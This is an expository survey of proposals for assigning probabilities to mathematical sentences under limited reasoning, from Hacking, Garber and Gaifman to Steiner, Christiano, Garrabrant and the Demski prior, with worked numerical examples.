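Ian Hacking's remedy was to count a sentence as possible for a person until that person has proved its negation. He kept the betting argument, but a set of bets now shows that the person is irrational only if it loses money in every case they have not yet ruled out.

A reasoner might consider three sentences about the trillionth prime: A is "it ends in 3", B is "it ends in 7", and C is "its square ends in 9". A whole number's square ends in 9 exactly when the number ends in 3 or 7, so C is true exactly when A or B is. A reasoner who has not noticed this must allow for eight combinations of truth values.

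| What the person has noticed | Cases left | Prices that avoid a sure loss |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 8 | any prices from 0 to $1 |
| C is true exactly when A or B is | 4 | C costs at least as much as A and as B, and at most their sum |
| also that A and B exclude each other | 3 | C costs exactly the sum of A and B |

Prices of 25 cents for A, 25 for B and 20 for C are acceptable at first. If the person buys A and sells C, they lose at least 5 cents in six of the eight cases, but they gain 95 cents in the two cases where A is true and C is false. Once they see that A implies C, they can rule out those two cases, and the loss is certain. Philosophers have since made the same argument using accuracy instead of money. They reject a set of prices if another set would be closer to the truth in every remaining case.

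This removes omniscience, but it places only very weak constraints on someone who has done little thinking. A person who has not noticed that φ∧ψ and φ∧¬ψ together make up φ can give all three probability 1/2. It is also unclear whether someone who has proved φ and proved that φ implies ψ has ruled out ¬ψ. If such steps always count, omniscience returns, since every proof consists of them. If they don't always count, it is unclear which ones do.

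### New atoms for "A implies B"

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), Daniel Garber considered making coherence relative to a person's logical knowledge. He decided against it because he thought it would preserve little of the mathematics of probability, and because he did not want the disputed notion of knowledge in the foundations. His own solution is still close in spirit to Hacking's.

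Garber took his problem from the philosopher Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein argued for his gravitational field equations by showing that they explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. If this evidence e already has probability 1, then P(h|e), the probability of the hypothesis h given e, equals P(h), so e cannot raise Einstein's confidence in h. Garber's answer is that Einstein's confidence rose because he discovered that h implies e, which a logically omniscient reasoner would already have known.

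The statistician I. J. Good had already proposed letting probabilities evolve. A reasoner who finds that h implies e sets P(e|h) to 1 and adjusts the other probabilities as needed. Garber points out that this method does not determine whether h becomes more or less probable. It also fails in Einstein's case, where e was already certain, because P(e|h) is then 1 from the start and there is nothing to adjust.

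His alternative is to add new atomic sentences to the language. For any sentences A and B of a simple language without quantifiers, "A ⊢ B" becomes a further atom, which the reasoner reads as "A implies B". The probability calculus treats it as an unanalysed whole, like "it is raining". Coherence then demands certainty only about truth-functional tautologies of the enlarged language, and "A ⊢ B" is not one. To give the new atoms some of the meaning of implication, Garber adds one condition:

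P(A ∧ B ∧ (A ⊢ B)) = P(A ∧ (A ⊢ B)).

In words, the reasoner assigns probability 0 to the case where A is true and implies B but B is false. Garber proves that some coherent assignment meets this condition and still gives every such atom a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except where A is a tautology and B a contradiction. He also proves that learning an implication can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose evidence was already certain. With e certain, four cases remain. The first column of weights is Garber's example, and the other two use the same method.

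| Case | Garber's weights | Other weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| h is true and implies e | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| h is true and does not imply e | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| h is false and implies e | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| h is false and does not imply e | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| P(h) before the discovery | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| P(h) after the discovery | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Discovering that h implies e raises P(h) exactly when the reasoner had thought this implication more likely if h was true than if h was false. Garber reports that he could find no illuminating description of when a reasoner ought to think so. Equal weights make the two probabilities the same, so a reasoner who starts from them learns nothing about h from the implication. This is the difficulty Carnap had with equal weights, except that the reasoner fails to learn from proofs instead of observed cases.

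Garber's condition also does very little to tie the new atoms to proof. He notes that it would hold if "A ⊢ B" meant "A and B". It does not make implication transitive either, so a reasoner may be certain that A implies B and that B implies C while giving "A implies C" a probability of 0.1. Transitivity can be added, but Garber warns that each added condition brings the reasoner closer to omniscience. The reasoner still has to know every tautology, and checking one with 100 atoms by truth table takes about 10^30 rows.

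### Limiting the sentences instead of the proofs

One natural way to make implication depend on actual proofs again is to limit their length. Say that φ implies ψ if and only if there is a proof of ψ from φ with at most 1,000 lines. Now suppose that the shortest proof of ψ from φ has 600 lines, the shortest proof of χ from ψ has 700, and the shortest proof of χ from φ joins the two, for a total of 1,300. Then φ implies ψ and ψ implies χ, but φ does not imply χ.

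Without transitivity, mutual implication no longer sorts sentences into equivalence classes, so there is no Boolean algebra to put probabilities on. Inequalities between probabilities are still transitive, so if P(φ) ≤ P(ψ) and P(ψ) ≤ P(χ), then P(φ) ≤ P(χ), even if the reasoner cannot complete a 1,300-line proof. A long enough chain of short implications can therefore force certainty about a theorem whose proof is far over the limit, which the limit was supposed to prevent.

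Gaifman's *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004) gives a four-step construction that restricts which sentences may appear in a proof.

1. Fix a finite set S of sentences that are available to the agent, some of them axioms.
2. Accept a proof only if every line of it belongs to S. A sentence φ locally implies ψ if such a proof leads from φ and the axioms in S to ψ.
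3. Treat φ and ψ as equivalent if each locally implies the other.
4. Combine the equivalence classes with "and", "or" and "not" to get a finite Boolean algebra, and require the agent's probabilities to be coherent on that algebra.

Local implication is transitive because one can write the proof of the second implication after the proof of the first, and every line of the result still belongs to S. Because S is finite, it indirectly limits the length of proofs. No proof needs to repeat a line, so if S has 1,000 members, 1,000 lines are always enough. Two joined proofs always fit within this limit once repeated lines are deleted.

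A program can also decide which members of S follow from a premise. It starts with the premise and the axioms in S, adds any member of S that follows from those it already has, and stops when it finds nothing new. Rosser's theorem rules out computable coherent assignments over all of PA, but it does not rule out this approach. The agent's probabilities may well be incoherent over PA as a whole, but no proof within S reveals the incoherence.

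The fourth step requires S to contain a representative of every combination of the sentences in question, plus the lines of logic that connect them. Three unconnected sentences have 256 combinations with different truth tables, and five have more than four billion, so an agent can realistically meet this requirement for only a few questions at a time. Garber had similarly compared his kind of Bayesian reasoning to a hand-held calculator for particular problems, rather than a scientific robot that digests everything.

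The trillionth prime shows how the algebra depends on S. If S contains the ten sentences about its last digit and enough logic to show that exactly one is true, the algebra has ten atoms. Adding the few lines that rule out 5 and the even digits leaves four atoms. If S also includes every line of the calculation that finds the prime, "it ends in 3" becomes a theorem. With equal weights on the atoms, the ticket's price rises from 10 cents to 25 cents to $1, and the prices are coherent at each stage.

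### A number that passes random tests

Gaifman's main example is primality. Dividing a 400-digit odd number by every candidate up to its square root could take around 10^200 steps, so the agent cannot carry out that search. It can, however, use Michael Rabin's quick randomized test.

The test writes n − 1 as 2^s·d, where d is odd, and picks a number b at random from 1 to n − 1. It then raises b to the powers d, 2d, 4d and so on up to 2^(s−1)·d, and takes the remainder of each on division by n. If the first remainder is 1 or any of them is n − 1, n passes. A prime passes for every b, while a composite number passes for at most a quarter of the choices. The number 9 reaches this limit, since it passes only for b = 1 and b = 8 out of 8 choices. For 15 the share is lower, at 2 out of 14.

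The choice of b is random in the ordinary sense, but the primality of n is not. A logically omniscient reasoner gives "n is prime" probability 0 or 1 before the first test, so passing tests cannot change it. On a local algebra the sentence can have a probability in between, and Bayes' rule applies. If n passes k tests with independently chosen values of b,

P(prime | passes) / P(composite | passes) ≥ 4^k × P(prime) / P(composite),

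because a prime passes them all with certainty and a composite number does so with probability at most 4^−k. After ten tests the odds that n is prime are therefore at least 4^10, or 1,048,576, times what they were.

The prior odds have to come from somewhere else. Near N, about one number in ln N is prime, and ln N is about 999 for N = 10^434. In a range of numbers up to that size, at least one in 1,000 is prime. If the agent uses 1/1000 as the prior, the odds that n is prime start at 1 to 999 and rise to at least 1,048,576 to 999 after ten passes. The chance that n is composite is then at most 0.00095, which is less than 2^−10. After fifty passes, that chance is below 999/2^100, which is less than 2^−90.

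An agent who begins with probability 1/2 gets much stronger conclusions from the same tests.

| Tests passed | Greatest chance that n is composite, prior 1/1000 | Greatest chance that n is composite, prior 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.00095 | 0.00000095 |
| 50 | 8 × 10^−28 | 8 × 10^−31 |

Starting from a prior of 1/2 has the same effect as adding roughly five tests that nobody has run. After fifty tests, the difference hardly matters in practice. Even a prior of one in a billion that n is prime would leave less than one chance in 2^70 that n is composite. The evidence here is strong enough to make up for a poor prior, but evidence about an open conjecture rarely is.

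### What supports one in a thousand

Both priors are coherent on the local algebra, so Gaifman's construction gives no reason to prefer either. The 1/1000 prior rests on a theorem about how common primes are and on the assumption that n is typical of the range. Drawing n at random would justify that assumption. If someone chose n another way, the figure might be badly wrong, although the limit of 1/4 on each test holds for every odd composite number. The prior also depends on the range. Counting only odd numbers doubles it to 1/500, and counting only numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 raises it to 1/400.

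The argument for assigning probability 1/2 to a number being prime is that there are two possible answers. Near 10^434, about 1 number in 1,000 is prime. Suppose an agent draws 1,000 numbers at random from that range and, for each one, pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the number is prime. The agent spends $500 and can expect to get back about $1.

MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, offers a way to compare such rules. The best answer for a single mathematical sentence is its truth value, and a program could have that value written into it. MacFie therefore evaluates a rule over a whole class of questions and considers only rules that run within a fixed limit on resources. One standard penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). An answer of 1/2 then receives a penalty of 0.25 every time.

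Judged by worst-case penalty, no feasible rule can beat always answering 1/2 unless a feasible program can solve the problem exactly. To keep every penalty below 0.25, a rule would have to put every true sentence above 1/2 and every false one below it. Rounding its answers to 0 or 1 would then solve the problem. This supports the one-half rule, but MacFie calls the result trivial and turns to average performance on questions that come up in practice. If one number in 1,000 is prime, always answering 1/1000 has an average penalty of about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for always answering 1/2.

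The right probability also depends on how tightly the reasoner's resources are limited. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a method that determines with certainty whether a number is prime, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. Many theorists treat any such method as feasible, and by that standard the right probability for "n is prime" is always 0 or 1. Explaining why 1/1000 was ever sensible requires a tighter limit. MacFie also leaves out problems that no program can decide, because a bet on a sentence with neither a proof nor a refutation has no defined outcome. MacFie's account therefore excludes the independent sentences, where uniform priors did so badly.

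The approach also remains subjective, because somebody has to choose the class of questions. MacFie discusses a conjecture of Gödel's that, for every n, at least one digit of π between the nth and the n²th is not 0. Gödel thought its probability approached 1 as one checked larger n, and the logician George Boolos wondered at which n it would pass 0.999. If the digits behaved like independent random draws, a run of zeros from the 100th to the 10,000th would have a chance of roughly 10^−9,900, and the conjecture's probability would pass 0.999 at a very small n. But that result depends on grouping the digits of π with random sequences, and someone who groups the conjecture with other unproved general statements will get a different one.

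Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, return to Savage's challenge of how anyone can learn from thinking or computing alone. They propose to let the reasoner be incoherent about mathematics and to use the rate of incoherence as a guide. This rate compares the loss a bookmaker can guarantee with the size of the bets. The choice of which bets to count needs care. Suppose the reasoner sets a price for a $1 ticket on each possible value of a remote digit of π. If each ticket is priced at 10 cents, a bookmaker who knows the digit can buy the winning ticket and make 90 cents. At 50 cents each, the same purchase makes only 50 cents, so 50 cents looks better when judged by the worst loss on a single ticket. But at that price any bookmaker can sell all ten tickets and make $4 without calculating anything, while nobody can exploit the 10-cent prices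 without first working out the digit.

A uniform prior on a local algebra has a simpler problem because S seldom stays fixed for long. Some later proposals use maximum entropy to fill in the probabilities of a finite pool of sentences, which gives the atoms equal weights if there are no other constraints. Suppose the agent prices tickets on the four possible last digits of the trillionth prime at 25 cents each, then begins to consider the sentence "it ends in 33". This splits the case "it ends in 3" in two, making five atoms. Equal weights then raise the price of the ticket on 3 to 40 cents, although the agent has found no new evidence about the last digit.

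## Maximum entropy over the sentences an agent has considered (2012–2014)

In *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, Charlie Steiner, who writes as Manfred on the forum LessWrong, introduces a general method through a game. A robot has ten seconds to name a digit, and it gets a cookie if the trillionth prime ends in that digit. That is too little time for the full calculation, but the robot can prove a few things. Steiner proposes that it prove what time allows and then adopt the maximum entropy distribution over the truth assignments consistent with its theorems.

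### Prove first, then spread belief

Steiner starts from the physicist E. T. Jaynes's view that deduction is the special case of probability in which every number is 0 or 1. On this view, "A implies B" means P(A∧B) = P(A), so if A has probability 1, B does too. A robot that applied this equation to every valid implication would be logically omniscient. Steiner keeps the laws of probability but applies the equation only to implications that the robot has derived in time, whereas Gaifman limited the sentences that a proof may use. To the robot, any sentence beyond this time limit is only a string of symbols, even "1 + 1 = 2" if its proof comes too late.

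If the robot is considering N sentences, their joint truth table has 2^N rows. Each theorem rules out the rows that contradict it. If there are no other constraints, the maximum entropy distribution gives equal weight to every remaining row, so P(A) is the fraction of the remaining rows in which A is true. Benja Fallenstein, another LessWrong contributor, had described much the same calculation, in which the reasoner starts with a uniform prior over all sets of sentences and conditions it on a long list of theorems.

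For the trillionth prime, the robot starts with ten sentences, one for each possible last digit, and 1,024 rows, so each digit has probability 1/2. Proving that at least one of the sentences is true removes one row and raises each digit's probability to 512/1023. The robot then needs 45 short theorems, one for each pair of digits, to rule out two sentences being true together. That leaves ten rows, or four once the robot has ruled out 5 and the even digits. If it runs out of time at this point, it is indifferent between 1, 3, 7 and 9, which is the behaviour Steiner wanted to explain.

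The method also fixes the incoherence of the one-half rule, at least when the robot works out "and", "or" and "not" using truth tables. Two unconnected sentences φ and ψ each get probability 1/2, while φ∧ψ and φ∧¬ψ each get 1/4.

### True theorems can lower the probability of a true sentence

Steiner's main example has three sentences, A, B and C, exactly one of which is true. The robot discovers this in four steps.

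| Theorem the robot proves | Rows left | Rows with A | P(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | 8 | 4 | 4/8 |
| at least one of A, B and C is true | 7 | 4 | 4/7 |
| A and B are not both true | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| A and C are not both true | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| B and C are not both true | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The last theorem raises the probability of A even though it does not mention A. Earlier theorems had deleted the row in which all three sentences are true, but not the row in which B and C are true and A is false. The last theorem deletes that row too. The robot therefore cannot limit its updates to the sentences that a theorem mentions. Steiner's solution is to track which sentences the theorems have linked to A, which others they have linked to those, and so on.

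Steiner also asks, as an exercise, whether a further theorem can make the right answer less probable. The table shows that it can. If A is true, two true theorems in a row lower its probability from 4/7 to 1/4, and it ends at 1/3, below where it started. This is awkward because Steiner wanted the correct answer to become more probable the longer the robot runs.

If the robot proves the three exclusions first, P(A) changes from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/4 and finally 1/3. The final value doesn't depend on the order of the proofs, since the distribution depends only on which theorems the robot has proved. But if the robot runs out of time halfway, its probability for A does depend on the order, so whoever chooses the order can influence its bets.

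A true theorem never deletes the row with the actual truth values of all three sentences, so the weight of that row rises at every step, from 1/8 to 1/7, 1/5, 1/4 and 1/3. A robot that had to bet on the whole row would be better off after each proof, though one that has to bet on A might not be.

### Consequences count against a sentence

Suppose the robot has proved that φ implies each of n other sentences, and has proved nothing else about them. If φ is true, all n are true, which accounts for one row. If φ is false, the others can have any pattern of truth values, which accounts for 2^n rows. So

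P(φ) = 1/(1 + 2^n),

which is 1/9 for n = 3 and 1/1025 for n = 10. If instead n sentences each imply φ, the same count gives P(φ) = 2^n/(1 + 2^n), or 8/9 and 1024/1025. With k sufficient conditions and m consequences, the odds on φ are 2^k to 2^m. Every consequence that the robot discovers halves the odds, and every sufficient condition doubles them.

A sentence with many consequences makes a strong claim, which is some reason to give it a lower probability. Coherence requires φ to be no more probable than its least probable consequence, but it does not require a probability anywhere near as low as 1/1025. That number comes from treating the consequences as separate coin flips whenever φ is false, and the robot has no evidence that they behave this way. Mathematicians have derived many results from the unproven Riemann hypothesis and have not treated this as evidence against it. Under maximum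 entropy, twenty otherwise unrelated consequences would put its probability below one in a million.

Goldbach's conjecture shows how much a sentence's probability depends on which other sentences the robot is considering. If the robot considers the conjecture along with ten sentences, each saying that a particular large even number is a sum of two primes, the conjecture gets probability 1/1025. The robot deletes rows as it confirms each of the ten sentences, and after the tenth the conjecture has probability 1/2. If the robot then starts to consider ten more even numbers, the probability drops back to 1/1025, even though the robot now has more evidence for the conjecture than it did at the start.

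The conjecture's probability also depends on how the cases are worded. Instead of ten separate cases, the robot could consider ten cumulative ones: "the first number is a sum of two primes", "the first two are", and so on up to all ten. Each implies the one before it, and the conjecture implies the last. If the robot has proved only these implications, 12 rows are left, because once a sentence in the chain is false, all the stronger ones are false. The conjecture is true in one of those rows, so its probability is 1/12 instead of 1/1025.

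A larger pool does not solve the problem. According to Hahn (2013), in *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, participants at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, wanted a prior over a finite set of sentences to satisfy, among other things, the following condition. The probabilities should approach a coherent limit as the set grows to include the whole language, regardless of the order in which sentences join it. Equal weights on rows fail this condition. Adding ten consequences of φ gives it probability 1/1025. Adding twenty sufficient conditions then raises this to 1024/1025, twenty more consequences bring it back to 1/1025, and the alternation can continue forever. If φ is independent of PA, there is an unlimited supply of suitable sentences. For any other member γ of a family of independent generators that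 contains φ, φ∨γ can serve as a consequence and φ∧γ as a sufficient condition.

In response to Fallenstein's LessWrong post *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, a reader suggested giving equal weight to all consistent assignments, as a simpler alternative to the priors the workshop had discussed. Someone replied by asking whether the probabilities converge as the set of sentences grows. Another participant, answering a similar suggestion, said that they definitely do not.

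### A conjunction more probable than its parts

Row counting handles conjunctions correctly only if the robot breaks compound sentences into their parts. Steiner's robot does not always do this, because it may treat a sentence in its pool as a single unit and learn only later that the sentence is equivalent to a conjunction of two others.

Let K be such a unit, with the meaning "φ and ψ". Suppose the robot has proved nothing about K but has proved that φ and some other sentence χ are not both true. Three of the four rows for φ and χ remain, and φ is true in one of them, so φ has probability 1/3, while K still has 1/2. A bookmaker who knows what K means can sell the robot a ticket on K for 50 cents, buy one on φ from it for 33 cents, and be sure of a profit of at least 17 cents.

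Once the robot proves that K is equivalent to φ∧ψ, each row for φ, ψ and χ determines the truth value of K. φ is true in two of the six remaining rows and K in one, so their probabilities are 1/3 and 1/6. The probability of φ has not changed, because a sentence that the robot can fully define in terms of the others adds no rows.

The problem is worse when a proof is half finished. If the robot has established only that K implies φ, four rows remain for φ, χ and K. The probability of φ rises from 1/3 to 1/2 because K counts as a sufficient condition for it. This increase has no mathematical justification, since anyone can form a conjunction that includes φ, and it will always imply φ.

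Steiner replies to such worries that the robot cannot contradict itself in its own calculations, since it treats K as an atom until the proof arrives. This is true, and Hacking's approach has the same defence, but it still leaves the robot open to losses against anyone who can recognise a conjunction.

### The cost of counting

Maximum entropy was meant to help a robot that has no time to finish its proofs, but computing the probabilities is also hard. To find P(A), the robot has to count the truth-table rows that its theorems allow and how many of those make A true. With 50 linked sentences there are about 10^15 rows, which would take 13 days to check at a billion rows per second. With 100 sentences it would take about 40 trillion years.

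There are cleverer methods than going through every row, but probably none is fast in all cases. #P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are, where a program can quickly check any proposed solution. Counting the rows that satisfy a list of constraints is #P-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

Counting the rows that satisfy a list of theorems remains #P-complete even if every theorem states only that two particular sentences are not both true, like the last three in Steiner's example. Finding a single such row is trivial, because one can make every sentence false, but Dan Roth showed in 1996 that even approximating the count is intractable.

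P(A) is much easier to compute for some pools. If the links between sentences form a tree, a program can count the rows branch by branch. If the theorems divide 1,000 sentences into unconnected groups of ten, the robot only has to look at the 1,024 rows for the group that contains A. Steiner's bookkeeping of linked sentences exploits this. But mathematics has many links between subjects that seem unrelated, and each new link can merge two groups. P(A) is itself a mathematical fact, and in bad cases the robot cannot work it out in time.

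### Adding up entropies one sentence at a time

At the 2013 workshop Paul Christiano suggested an objective that avoids truth tables. Hahn presents it as a naive version of the idea. A finite pool contains every sentence together with its negation, and each sentence φ has a weight μ(φ) = 2^−(length of φ). Among the assignments that are coherent as far as the pool can tell, the reasoner picks the one with the largest value of

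−Σ μ(φ) P(φ) log P(φ),

where the sum runs over the sentences in the pool. The workshop note omits the minus sign. Without it the formula would reward dogmatism, because P log P is negative for every probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the largest possible total would come from being certain about everything.

If a negation sign lengthens a sentence by one bit, ¬φ has half the weight of φ, and the entropy-maximizing probability for a φ with no links to other sentences is about 0.45. To avoid this, the calculations below give a sentence and its negation the same weight. The pair then contributes that weight times the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P(φ), which is highest when P(φ) = 1/2.

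This greatly reduces the computation. A pool of 100 sentences has 100 unknown probabilities instead of 10^30 rows, and the coherence conditions are simple equations relating those probabilities. Standard optimisation methods can handle problems of this kind.

This objective also removes the penalty for having consequences. Suppose again that the pool contains φ and n sentences that φ implies. If all of them have probability 1/2, no consequence is less probable than φ, and every sentence contributes its maximum entropy. So φ gets probability 1/2 for any n.

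If φ implies χ and both have probability 1/2, then "χ and not φ" has probability 0. The reasoner is therefore certain that χ implies φ. The same holds for φ's other consequences, so the reasoner treats every sentence in the pool as equivalent. If φ is Goldbach's conjecture and χ is an unchecked case of it, a proof of that case would make the reasoner certain of the conjecture.

Including "χ and not φ" in the pool prevents this, because its own entropy then counts. Let w be its weight relative to those of φ and χ, which have equal weights, and let d be its probability. By symmetry, the best assignment has P(φ) = (1 − d)/2 and P(χ) = (1 + d)/2. Setting the derivative to zero gives

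ln((1 + d)/(1 − d)) = w ln((1 − d)/d).

| Relative weight w | P(φ) | P(χ) | P(φ) once χ is proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| not in the pool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/1024 (ten bits longer) | 0.499 | 0.501 | 0.994 |
| 1/8 (three bits longer) | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 1 (same length) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |

Equal weights give the same result as row counting. If the weights decrease with length, proving a single consequence of a conjecture can raise it from even odds to near certainty. How strongly χ supports φ therefore depends on the number of bits needed to write "χ and not φ" in a particular notation, which has nothing to do with the mathematics.

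### Starting from the length of a sentence

Christiano developed a fuller method in his 2014 report *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*. According to its abstract, which MIRI's *New report* reproduces, the method is a tractable algorithm for assigning probabilities to first-order sentences and updating them on observations. Christiano describes the main technical difficulty as relaxing logical consistency for a bounded reasoner without losing useful inferences. He also treats mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so that observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics.

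Steiner's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Logical Probabilities* gives a simplified version of the method in four steps.

1. Choose a finite set of sentences, along with their negations.
2. Impose a weakened form of consistency that a program can check quickly for any two sentences. For example, a sentence and its double negation must have equal probability.
3. Define a starting function that is larger for shorter sentences.
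4. Among the assignments that meet the constraints, choose the one closest to the starting function, as measured by cross-entropy.

Cross-entropy is closely related to the relative entropy that Hutter and colleagues minimise. A long sentence does not automatically get a tiny probability, because the probabilities of the sentence and its negation must add up to 1. Steiner explains that a sentence the reasoner knows nothing about gets 1/2, and that length matters only when several options have different lengths.

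The probabilities that the trillionth prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9 can depend on how numbers are written. If we ignore negations, the closest fit to the starting function gives exclusive and exhaustive options probabilities proportional to their starting weights. In decimal notation the four sentences are equally long, so a ticket on each costs 25 cents. The formal language of arithmetic often represents a number as a row of successor signs in front of 0, so 1 takes one sign and 9 takes nine. If each sign adds one bit to a sentence's length, the weights for 1, 3, 7 and 9 are in the ratio 256 : 64 : 4 : 1. A ticket on 1 would cost 79 cents, and a ticket on 9 about a third of a cent.

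Steiner concedes that the starting function is essential for guarantees about inductive learning, but questions what information justifies treating longer sentences as less likely. A reasoner has no such information about the last digit of a prime. The preference for short sentences is easier to defend for rival general hypotheses, because it lets a simple pattern keep a reasonable probability while its many complicated competitors share the rest.

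*Logical Induction* (2016) raises a different objection to Christiano's method. It groups the method with Hacking's and Demski's because all three apply the rule that P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B only after someone has proved the implication. This leaves open what the reasoner should do before then, when it only suspects that A implies B. The same objection applies to Steiner's robot, which deletes rows when it has a theorem but makes no adjustment for a suspicion.

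### What two-at-a-time checks miss

Weak consistency checks take little computation, but incoherent probabilities can pass them. For example, Keynes's book of unknown colour might be given probability 1/2 for each of three colours. Any two of these probabilities are compatible, because those two colours could be the only possibilities and equally likely. But all three together are incoherent, because they add up to more than 1.

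Christiano's report describes a way to detect such cases without a truth table. As Kramár explains in *A tractable interpretable formulation of approximate conditioning for pairwise specified probability distributions*, a reasoner can store the probability that each sentence is true and the probability that each pair of sentences is true together. For 100 sentences, that is 5,050 numbers. In any coherent assignment, the matrix of these numbers is positive semidefinite, meaning that no weighted sum of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) has a negative average square.

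If the matrix also has a row for a sentence that is certainly true, Keynes's numbers fail the test. Let X be the number of true colour sentences. Its average is 3/2. Since no two colours can hold together, X is always 0 or 1, so X² = X and the average of X² is also 3/2. The variance of X would then be 3/2 − 9/4 = −3/4, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative.

Updating is harder. If the reasoner learns φ1, the new probability of φ2 is P(φ1∧φ2)/P(φ1), and the reasoner has stored both numbers. But the new probability of φ2∧φ3 depends on the probability that all three sentences are true, which the reasoner has not stored. The reasoner could compute it from the maximum entropy distribution over complete truth assignments that matches the stored pairs, but Kramár notes that this seems intractable for many sentences. In his report, Christiano instead treats the truth values as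 continuous quantities with a normal distribution, for which there are simple formulas. But then even the new probability of φ2 may differ from P(φ1∧φ2)/P(φ1).

Kramár modifies the method so that the ratio comes out right after one update, but further updates can go badly wrong. Take three sentences that each have probability 1/3, and let each pair have a small probability ε of being true together. These are nearly the values that Steiner's A, B and C end up with. If the reasoner learns that two of the sentences are true after all, the formula gives the third a probability of

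(−1 + 15ε)/(1 + 9ε),

which is about −0.78 for ε = 0.01. The normal distribution has learned that the three truth values nearly always add up to 1. When two of them are 1, it infers that the other must be close to −1. Kramár discusses several repairs, for example confining the continuous values to a sphere or a ball, but these make the distribution much harder to calculate with.

### The best score in the worst case

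Scott Garrabrant, first author of *Inductive Coherence*, proposed a prior based on a score rather than on entropy. Every sentence φ of the language gets a positive weight μ(φ), for example one that halves with each extra bit of length, and the weights add up to 1. The score of an assignment P in a completion of the theory is the sum of μ(φ) log2 P(φ) over the sentences true in that completion and μ(φ) log2(1 − P(φ)) over the sentences false in it. The highest possible score is 0. Garrabrant's prior is the assignment whose lowest score over all completions is as high as possible.

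The one-half rule scores −1 in every completion. Garrabrant proves that a unique assignment has the best worst-case score and that this assignment is coherent. If P(φ) differed from P(φ∧ψ) + P(φ∧¬ψ), one could adjust the three numbers to improve the score by the same amount in every completion, so P would not have the best worst-case score.

Suppose φ implies χ, and a pool contains φ, χ and "χ and not φ" with equal weights. Then either both φ and χ are true, only χ is true, or neither is. Probabilities of 1/3 for φ, 2/3 for χ and 1/3 for "χ and not φ" score about −0.918 in all three cases, which is better than the one-half rule's −1. Garrabrant measures incoherence by the largest improvement that is possible in every case at once. For the one-half rule on this pool, it is about 0.082 bits.

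These are the same probabilities that Christiano's sum of entropies gave in the last row of the table. To see why, suppose an adversary draws the completion at random from a mixture with probabilities Q. A reasoner who knows the mixture does best by reporting Q, and then expects to lose the weighted sum of the entropies of all the sentences. So the adversary should choose the coherent Q that maximizes that sum. By the minimax theorem, the same Q is also the assignment with the smallest worst-case loss. If sentences and their negations have equal weights, Garrabrant's prior is therefore Christiano's 2013 rule with the whole language as the pool and with full coherence in place of checks inside the pool.

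Using the whole language removes the arbitrary choice of a pool, because every compound sentence is included. The sentences are still weighted, so the probabilities change with the notation. The computational advantage is also lost, because Garrabrant's prior is coherent over the whole theory, and no program can compute it if that theory is PA. Garrabrant found it interesting mainly for its mathematical properties and thought the Demski prior considerably better.

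## Priors built from randomly generated theories (2012–2015)

The Demski prior gives a sentence the probability that a randomly generated theory contains it. Abram Demski proposed it in 2012, after considering why a well-known prior from the theory of prediction does not work for mathematical sentences.

### Bits that stand for sentences

The universal prior, which goes back to Solomonoff and Levin, gives probabilities to sequences of zeros and ones. It is defined using a computer that can run any program, takes coin flips as input, and prints its output from left to right. The prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the output begins with it. If a 50-bit program prints a sequence, the sequence has probability at least 2^−50, because that is the chance that the first 50 flips spell out the program.

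The universal prior is attractive because, for every computable distribution Q over sequences, there is a positive constant α such that the prior gives each sequence at least α times the probability that Q gives it. If α is 1/1024, someone using the universal prior needs at most ten more bits of evidence than someone using Q to reach the same conclusion, however long the sequence is.

One can apply the prior to mathematics by letting the nth bit stand for the truth value of the nth sentence in a numbered list. As noted earlier, the prior then does not reflect the logic of the sentences. Demski points out a subtler problem, which is that the programs have to print the bits in order, but a search for proofs does not settle sentences in that order. It may prove sentence 5 within a minute and sentence 2 only after a billion steps, and if sentence 2 is independent of the axioms, it never settles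 sentence 2 at all. A program that waits for sentence 2 may never print the bit for sentence 5, while one that guesses may have to contradict its guess later. No program can get all the bits right in order, because it would then compute a completion of PA, which Rosser's theorem rules out.

Programs could instead print pairs such as (40, 1), meaning "sentence 40 is true", in any order. This requires a rule for programs that print conflicting pairs, such as (40, 1) and later (40, 0). The rule could keep the earliest pair for each sentence, throw out any program that prints conflicting pairs, or keep the latest pair. Each rule allows at least everything that the previous one does, and Demski conjectures that each is strictly more powerful. Keeping the latest pair is too powerful, since no program can approximate the resulting prior. None of these rules makes the truth values logically consistent,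 so Demski turned to generating the theories themselves.

### A theory built one sentence at a time

The construction starts with a random grammar that generates a sentence through a series of choices with fixed probabilities, such as whether to begin with "for all", "not" or a predicate, and which variable to use. Predicates have numbers for names. At each step in generating a number, each of the ten digits has probability 1/11, as does ending the number. The name p7 therefore has probability 1/121, and p77 has probability 1/1331. Every sentence has positive probability, and long sentences are generally rare.

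The theory then grows as follows.

1. Draw a sentence from the grammar.
2. Discard it if it contradicts the sentences already in the theory. Otherwise add it.
3. Go back to step 1, and never stop.

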